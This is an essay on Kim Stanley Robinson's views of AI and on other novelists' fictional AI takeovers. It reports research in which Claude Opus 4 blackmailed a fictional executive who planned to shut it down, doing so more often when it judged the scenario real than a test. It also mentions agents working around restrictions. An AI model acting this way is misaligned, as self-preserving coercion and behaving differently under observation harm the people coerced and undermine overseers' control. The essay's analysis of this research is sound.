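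"Absolutely," said Robinson, and he took the idea further. He guessed that dystopias outnumber utopias by a thousand to one, or perhaps a hundred to one, though he said he didn't know. When someone asks a model what it wants, he said, its answer will draw on all the essays, warning editorials and science fiction about AI, and will be that it wants to take over the world. "It doesn't want it," he said, and he called the model a rather degraded mirror.

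The ratio is a guess, and it may be the wrong ratio to use, because the mirror claim depends on how AI behaves in texts about AI. *The Hunger Games*, for example, is a dystopia with no rebellious computer. Texts about AI probably do slant toward rebellion. Schwitzgebel (2026), a philosopher who also writes science fiction, describes a related slant in *Kim Stanley Robinson on the Value of Science Fiction*. He points out that stories nearly always make their talking machines conscious, because conscious machines raise the stakes and are easier to portray. Rebellion makes for a better plot than obedience for much the same reason.

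If Robinson is right that models reflect what people have written about AI, changing that writing should change the models. Tice and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, and varied the amount of text about AI in the training data and how the AI in that text behaved. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave noticeably more, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Both effects weakened but persisted after the kind of further training that companies use to turn a raw model into a helpful assistant.

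This is good evidence for Robinson's explanation, and it gives writers of utopias some reason to feel encouraged. He suggested a cruder version of the experiment, in which someone would tell ChatGPT to answer only from a British science fiction magazine and see whether it became more cheerful. But the models were small by the standards of 2026, and the researchers added synthetic documents made for the purpose, not novels, so nobody knows how much harm novels about robot uprisings do.

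Robinson is wrong to take the explanation as reassurance, because an account of where bad behaviour might come from is also a reason to expect some. In 2023 a chatbot could do little except talk, so it hardly mattered whether a threat was sincere. An AI agent can send emails and run programs, and these actions have real effects even if the agent is only copying a treacherous machine from a story.

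In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment that closely resembles a superintelligence story. They gave models control of an invented company's email account. From the emails, the models could learn that an executive was about to shut them down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of the runs. Any reader of thrillers could have predicted the blackmail, so perhaps the model was just continuing a familiar plot.

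In another version, the researchers asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was a test. A program that was merely finishing a story would have no obvious reason to make that distinction. But stories also contain machines that behave well while people are watching, and the model could have been copying those. It is hard to design an experiment that distinguishes a machine with a goal from a very thorough imitation of one, though the harm to the executive is much the same either way.

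### Not a file search

Robinson told McKinnon that a chatbot was "merely doing a file search" and compiling the results into "a gooey amalgam". This is wrong as a description of the language model behind the Bing chatbot, but the mistake is understandable because the chatbot also searched the web.

Before training, a language model's numbers are set more or less at random. The model takes in a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the numbers so that the piece that actually came next would have been a little more probable, and repeats this process an enormous number of times. After training, the model no longer has the text. It answers a question by calculating probabilities for the next piece, choosing a piece, adding it to the text so far and calculating again.

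Meta's Llama 2, which came out five months after the podcast, shows why a language model can't be a filing system. The smallest version consists of 7 billion numbers and takes up about 14 gigabytes. Meta trained it on two trillion pieces of text (roughly 8,000 gigabytes). The model is more than 500 times smaller than that text, whereas ordinary compression makes text only three or four times smaller. It can memorise some passages word for word, especially famous ones, but it mostly has to keep patterns that help with many texts at once. Some of those patterns are as shallow as Robinson thought. Others amount to methods, which is why a model can write a working program for a problem somebody made up that morning, while a file search could only return a program somebody had already written.

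His phrase about averaging is also misleading. A model predicts what comes next in the particular text it is given, so it continues a love letter very differently from a legal contract. His own idea about the British magazine depends on this, because telling a model which tradition to follow would achieve nothing if it only ever gave the average of everything it had read.

Comparing chatbots to mirrors also explains less of their behavior than it used to. After training a model on text, companies now use a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. A model might learn to get around an obstacle because doing so earned rewards, even if it had never read a story about it. Giving the model better books to read wouldn't correct that behavior, but changing what it is rewarded for might.

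Robinson expected his description to become outdated, saying that the programs were simple "at this point" and could become more sophisticated. He also said that an AI might eventually write a novel, given enough processing power, some ability to teach itself and good guidance from people. He found this far easier to believe than human travel to the stars.

### Names, power and draft laws

In an interview with Nature in December 2024, Robinson complained that "artificial intelligence" is a public-relations name, and he suggested replacements. He had been moving towards this view since *Aurora*, when he told Barnes & Noble that the words people use for computing are "deceptive" because the procedures have little to do with how humans think. He has a point, since a bank that says "the AI refused your loan" is hiding a decision that its managers made. But the name doesn't affect what the systems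 can do, and Claude would still have blackmailed the fictional executive if the field had always been called "applied statistics."

Early in 2025 he objected to using clean power for "chasing AGI" while people lack water and toilets. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. His objection reflects his concerns as a climate novelist and a socialist, and it doesn't depend on any view about brains or machine minds. The power is wasted if AGI is a fantasy, and it helps to cause harm if AGI is possible and as dangerous as Yudkowsky thinks. The objection fails only if AGI would arrive, remain under control and do more for poor people than the same electricity could do now. The heads of AI companies often promise something like that, but Robinson has doubted such promises from rich men for much of his career.

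Robinson isn't against every use of AI. In a 2024 conversation with the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, for *The future, accelerated*, he said that AI tools could help citizens write policy proposals, but also that malicious people could "pervert it from the top". He described the 2020s as a race in which "the bad and the good are both accelerating". The danger he had in mind was people using AI badly, not AI acting against people.

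He came back to the idea on 19 March 2025, when an audience member at the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco asked how representative government could work for eight billion people. *A Logic For The Future* (Robinson and Heintz, 2025) records his answer, in which he described a scheme he had recently heard about from Taiwan. Officials gather a group of citizens, somewhat like a jury, to discuss a political problem. A language model then turns the day's notes into two draft bills, which the legislature has agreed in advance to consider. "For once there's AI assistance that looks to be quite useful," he said. He added that the model could do in about 30 seconds what might take a person two months, and that the person's bias would get into the result anyway.

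But so would the model's, if it is the mirror he described to McKinnon. A program that has absorbed a thousand dystopias for every utopia has presumably absorbed other slants as well. A tired clerk who drops an awkward suggestion from the notes affects one bill, while a model used by fifty parliaments could drop the same kind of suggestion in all of them. The legislators would still vote, so people would remain responsible in Robinson's sense, but they would be voting on what the model had kept, and with 30-second drafts they might stop checking. Legislatures could guard against this by having several models draft each bill and letting the citizens compare the drafts with their notes.

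Robinson's interviews of 2026 add little about AI. Prengaman spoke to him in August about the climate, which will also be the subject of his next novel, set in the Arctic. He didn't discuss AI in an interview with Sam Matey early in the year either. On the podcast Crisis and Critique, which Schwitzgebel quotes, Robinson said that people who read a lot of science fiction learn that the future could plausibly go many different ways, and so they are "in some sense better prepared for whatever happens". Schwitzgebel doubts that this is true of real readers, and notes that someone could test it. If Robinson is right, though, the habit of mind he recommends is a reason to keep counting the Singularity among the things that might happen.

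## Robinson's fictional AIs and other authors who take AI takeover seriously

When Robinson said in 2012 that intention would always stay with people, he was promoting a novel in which computers secretly coordinate with one another. Three years later he published a novel in which a computer puts down a civil war. A novelist doesn't have to believe his plots, but to write these two Robinson had to decide what would happen to people if machines did have minds.

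### The qubes of *2312*

A qube is a small quantum computer, and some of those in *2312* act as minds. The heroine, Swan, has a qube called Pauline in her head. Pauline makes Swan's allies nervous, and they keep asking whether she can turn it off.

Collins (2013), in *The Networked Frontier*, describes how qubes communicate in secret across the Solar System while conspirators on Venus build human-looking bodies for them. Then someone attacks Terminator, a city on Mercury that moves on rails to stay ahead of the sunrise. The weapon is a swarm of rocks, each a few metres across, launched on separate paths that meet just above the planet. Each rock is too small to trigger Mercury's defences, and by the time the rocks converge it is too late to stop them. The rails break, and the sun's heat destroys the city. Inspector Genette, who investigates the attack, concludes that only quantum computers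 could have calculated the paths.

The qubes can pass as people and help design weapons that people couldn't design alone. But the attack came from a quarrel within the Venusian government, and human conspirators had the qubes' bodies made, so it is unclear how far the qubes were pursuing their own aims. Genette's side arrests the humanoid qubes and a few of the humans, and exiles them all on a starship. Swan lets some of the qubes escape, and Collins finds hints that the escaped qubes matter later.

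An arrest can solve the problem because these machines can't grow more powerful. Robinson told Lightspeed that he had limited his qubes to about 30 qubits, the units of a quantum computer. Larger machines keep losing the delicate quantum state they calculate with. The novel also has factories that build copies of themselves, but the qubes, unlike Good's ultraintelligent machine, can't design a much better successor.

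Robinson offered this limit as a guess, and said he could explain the physics only at his "English-major level". The number doesn't suit the story very well, because a good desktop computer can simulate a 30-qubit machine. Describing the machine's state takes 2³⁰ numbers, or about a billion, which fit into roughly 17 gigabytes of memory. But Robinson needed some limit, or the suspects Genette was chasing would have kept getting smarter.

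In the novel, he also wondered whether fast enough computers could run an economy without markets, and he had the space settlements' computers do this. He called the idea "very much a question rather than a statement". Exiling the humanoid qubes leaves in place the machines that plan the economy, which people would find much harder to give up.

### Ship takes command

Robinson had written much of *Aurora* before he dreamed that the starship told him it needed to be the narrator. He told McKinnon that he woke up, groaned and threw out his drafts, keeping a human point of view only in the first and last chapters.

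In the book, the engineer Devi asks Ship to write an account of the voyage. Ship has two centuries of recordings from every room but doesn't know which parts matter. It complains that it needs a "prioritizing algorithm", reads novels, and slowly learns to choose what to include. Clarke's *Neocybernetic Posthumanism and the AI Imaginary* (2021) treats Devi as something like Ship's mother, who brings it to awareness by talking to it.

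Devi dies before the landing. The settlers then find that the moon they came for carries a lethal infection, and when the survivors try to return to the ship, people on board kill them in the airlock. Fighting spreads. Ship locks the doors between the 24 enclosed landscapes, puts out fires with artificial rain and lowers the oxygen. When people ask what gives it the right, it answers in a thousand voices, just below the volume that causes pain, in a line quoted by Strange Horizons: "WE ARE THE RULE OF LAW." It then referees a debate in which the passengers agree to split up. One group stays to settle another moon, and Ship takes the other back towards Earth.

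This isn't quite an AI takeover, because Ship hands the decision back to the passengers. But they couldn't have forced it to, since it controlled their air. They were lucky that Ship wanted them to live and to choose for themselves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry about this situation, in which everything depends on the machine's goals, and Robinson imagined it turning out well.

In the interview that e-flux reprints, Robinson acknowledged that this is in tension with his view that computers will remain tools. He explained that he had imagined a quantum computer far faster than any we are likely to see, which gave him "license". That is a reasonable defence of the novel, but it also implies that his confidence about history depends on how capable computers become.

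The passengers chose where to go, which was arguably the important choice, but they could do so only because Ship stopped the fighting. Otherwise the winners would have decided for everyone. Ship made history, as a general would by stopping a civil war and then calling a vote.

In *Aurora*, Ship drops its passengers off as it passes Earth, then burns up near the Sun while trying to slow down. It calls itself "we" until the very end, when it says "I". McKinnon asked whether Robinson had considered letting Ship live and talk with humanity. Robinson said he had wanted the passengers to arrive as orphans, without the comfort of thinking that Ship would sort everything out for them. He had already banished the machine minds in *2312*, and his decision to destroy Ship leaves history to humans alone at the end of *Aurora*.

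Ship is unusual among fictional AIs. Clarke observes that fictional AIs tend to overpower people, like HAL in *2001*, or to leave them behind, like Wintermute in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* and Samantha in the film *Her*. In 2013 Robinson himself guessed that clever machines would ignore people and move on, which is the second of these plots. Ship instead comes to think that getting its passengers home is "a labor of love" that gives its existence meaning. Robinson portrays Ship's will very convincingly, though he doubted that computers would ever have one.

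### Writing a takeover and expecting one

Vernor Vinge wrote about a runaway superintelligence and thought a real one was likely. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature vary across the galaxy. Thought is impossible near the centre. Further out, where Earth lies, minds can be about as clever as people, and at the edge they can become almost godlike. A human expedition to the edge opens an archive about five billion years old and follows its recipes to build a computer network that seems safe because it is local. The network wakes up as a superintelligence called the Blight, which conquers civilisations, turns their people into puppets and kills another superintelligence.

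A year later, Vinge warned in his essay about a locked-up machine that gives its guards helpful advice, and the recipes are advice of that kind. The police deal with Robinson's qubes, whereas the Blight's enemies can stop it only by changing the laws of nature across a large part of the galaxy so that no superhuman mind can exist there, which ruins countless innocent civilisations.

Vinge was calmer in his interview with *Reason*. He thought nuclear war was the most likely threat to humanity's existence, and called the Singularity perhaps "the most likely of the noncatastrophes". He offered "no guarantees" that it would be pleasant. He thought many people would welcome it as the natural result of human effort if it were a thousand years away, but that the prospect of its arriving within 20 years made it frightening. He had also written *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), which would make him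 seem a sceptic to anyone who knew only that novel, because in it the Singularity never happens and rulers use technology to create a new kind of tyranny.

A reader would make the opposite mistake with the British novelist Charles Stross. His *Accelerando* (2005) follows a family through a Singularity in which software minds take the planets apart to build more computers, and the remaining humans have to flee. But in a 2011 blog essay, "Three Arguments Against the Singularity", Stross argued mainly that there is little reason to build a machine with a humanlike mind, because people want machines that do as they are told, and a humanlike one might refuse, get bored or deserve legal rights. He admitted that he couldn't prove there would be no sudden takeoff.

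Stross was right that customers don't want a bored computer. But they do want one that can work through a long task without supervision, and companies now sell such agents. Anthropic's incidents showed that an agent can work around its restrictions without having a humanlike mind.

Stross may have taken the title *Accelerando* from Robinson, who had used the musical term for speeding up in *Blue Mars* (1996). Robinson told Lightspeed that he had heard the title was a nod to his book but had never confirmed it with Stross, and he claimed only to have used the name first. In *Blue Mars* people live longer and spread through the Solar System faster and faster, while in Stross's book machines do most of the accelerating and leave people behind.

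### British minds

Robinson thinks British writers imagine AI more generously than Americans do. The examples he gave McKinnon included Stross, Ken MacLeod and, above all, Iain Banks (1954–2013). He admired Banks enough that he originally described a huge interior space in *2312* as having "a Banksian sublimity". He removed the phrase only because Banks, who had agreed to provide a quotation for the cover, thought it would look like an exchange of favours.

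In Banks's Culture novels, artificial Minds run a rich civilisation in which nobody has to work and people do more or less as they please. The Minds are far cleverer than people and mostly fond of them. By Robinson's standard this is a strange utopia, since the Minds make most of the important decisions. Banks saw the objection, and the hero of his first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas* (1987), fights in a war against the Culture because he hates a society run by machines.

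The national pattern is weaker than Robinson suggested. MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), the source of the joke that the Singularity is "the Rapture for nerds", has a heroine who wants to exterminate the uploaded minds living on Jupiter. Stephen Fry, one of the best-known novelists to endorse the fear of takeover, is also British.

Fry is better known as an actor, but he has written several novels, including *Making History* (1996), in which two men use a time machine to prevent Hitler's birth and a more competent dictator takes his place. In 2025 he endorsed the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. On the book's website, he says that they have studied AI for decades, that he has read scores of books on the subject and none explains it better, and that people are about to "sleepwalk into disaster".

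The first reason deserves some weight, though many people who have studied AI for decades disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares. The second is a reason to read the book, but good analogies make flawed arguments easier to follow too. Fry adds no new argument, so his endorsement mainly shows that a thoughtful novelist can read the case closely and find it convincing.

### Chiang's compiler

The American writer Ted Chiang is Robinson's most useful ally because he attacks the step in Good's argument that Robinson mostly passed over. Chiang's 1991 story "Understand" is about a man whose medical treatment makes him so intelligent that he can redesign his own mind. Thirty years later, in the New Yorker essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", he argued that machines won't improve their own intelligence in this way.

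His best example is the compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions that a computer can run. Suppose an engineer writes a new compiler whose translations run ten times faster than the old one's. The engineer first has to translate it with the old compiler, which gives a slow program that produces fast ones. The new compiler can then improve itself by translating its own code, which gives a fast program that produces fast ones. But the third round and every later one give exactly the same program as the second.

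This disproves the idea that self-improvement must continue once it starts. But a compiler is allowed to change only how fast a program runs, not what it does, while a system that does AI research can try a different method altogether.

Chiang's second argument for that case is that no single genius could design a better brain, and that human abilities grow because millions of people build on one another's tools. He is probably right about the lone genius, and therefore right to reject Good's picture of one machine designing the next. But an AI company can run thousands of copies of a model and let them share what they find, and those copies together are more like a civilisation than a genius. Epoch AI's test, in which leading models did badly at inventing a training technique, supports Chiang better than the compiler does.

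Chiang also denies that chatbots are conscious. Toohey (2026), in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, summarises his argument from The Atlantic. If someone asks a language model to write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, nobody believes it has created two conscious people. If the conversation is instead between a helpful chatbot and a user, the chatbot is as fictional as the model's Caesar, even when a real person types the user's lines.

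In *Aurora*, Ship similarly decides that its "I" is "nothing more or less than this narrative itself", though it adds that it is also bigger than its narrative. Robinson and Chiang could thus agree that a talking machine's self is a character in a text, but disagree about whether the machine is conscious. The passengers have a more practical concern, which is that Ship also operates the doors.

In October 2026 Chiang talked to the novelist Charlie Jane Anders, who had been wondering how to write about thinking machines without helping to advertise chatbots. Anders reports in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* that he advised setting the story so far from the present that nobody mistakes it for a forecast, or explaining carefully how the fictional machine works. Robinson had done both in *Aurora*. Chiang also suggested a story about an AI that proposes only terrible solutions to climate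 change.

Chiang worries mainly about power. He told Anders that it is easy to see how AI helps capital against labour and very hard to see how it could do the reverse. He also complained that the industry calls AI a tool, like a hammer, while promising that it will be "transformative in a way that hammers are not". Robinson, who dislikes the industry as much as Chiang does, also calls computers tools, but that description is reassuring only if they stay as limited as hammers.

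### Surpassing people, having aims and taking the blame

| Writer | Can machines surpass people? | Will they have aims of their own? | Who is to blame for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson | In speed and calculation | No, though Ship does | People |
| Vinge | Probably, within decades | Quite possibly, and dangerous ones | People, for racing to build them |
| Stross in 2011 | Unlikely, for lack of demand | Only if people want them to | People |
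| Chiang | Not by improving themselves | No, they serve their owners' aims | Owners and managers |
| Fry | Yes, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue | Yes, for the same reason | Everyone who is sleepwalking |

Robinson and the writers who take AI takeover seriously hardly disagree about blame. Even in Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the expedition is at fault for opening the archive. But the Blight, the superintelligence it releases, has escaped by the time anyone could punish the expedition's members, so blaming them helps nobody.

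The real dispute is in the first two columns, and the sceptics have different reasons for their doubts. Robinson argues that brains are mysterious, Stross's argument is about what customers want, and Chiang's is about how improvement works. All three could be right, but a discovery about brains wouldn't support Chiang's argument, and better evidence of machines doing research would weaken it far more than it would weaken Stross's.

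### What a novelist's forecast is worth

In the interview that Schwitzgebel discusses in *Kim Stanley Robinson on the Value of Science Fiction*, Robinson praised realism in stories about the future. He said that enough scientific detail makes a future plausible at every point, so that it "looks like it could happen, and therefore it might happen". Schwitzgebel thinks Robinson distorts the future for the sake of plot less than almost any other great science fiction writer. But he isn't convinced that realism makes a story more powerful, since fantasies also move people deeply.

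Another problem with Robinson's "therefore" is that detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true, because every added detail is one more thing that has to happen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1982 that even professional forecasters overlook this. One group of forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations with the United States than another group gave to a break in relations for any reason. The same caution applies to *Aurora* and to the detailed story of an AI takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares tell in their book.

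An anonymous reader pointed out under Schwitzgebel's post that fictional AIs are usually few and long-lived, because a plot needs characters, whereas real ones are likely to be numerous and short-lived. Schwitzgebel agreed. HAL and Ship are poor guides to a million copies of a model that a company starts in the morning and deletes by evening, although the qubes, with their secret network, are a little closer.

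Fiction can add to the list of things that might happen, but it can't show how likely they are. Vinge compared it with dreaming, because most dreams are nonsense but sometimes a person wakes up and realises they have underestimated a threat. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book although he doubts that AI is on course to cause human extinction. He said his doubt might be "a failure of imagination on my part", which is the kind of failure a novel can correct.

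In 2014 The New York Times asked Robinson to assess Isaac Asimov's predictions for that year, which the paper had published in 1964. Robinson told McKinnon that about half of them were right, including the growth of the population. Asimov had made his name with stories about brilliant robots, but he did not treat those stories as forecasts, and he predicted that the robots of 2014 would be neither common nor very good. His worst mistakes were about how people would live. He expected them to enjoy homes without windows and towns at the bottom of the sea, which Robinson blamed on Asimov's own dislike of open spaces. Robinson, a keen hiker who has never much liked the virtual-reality crowd, predicts that people will go on living in their bodies and running their own affairs.
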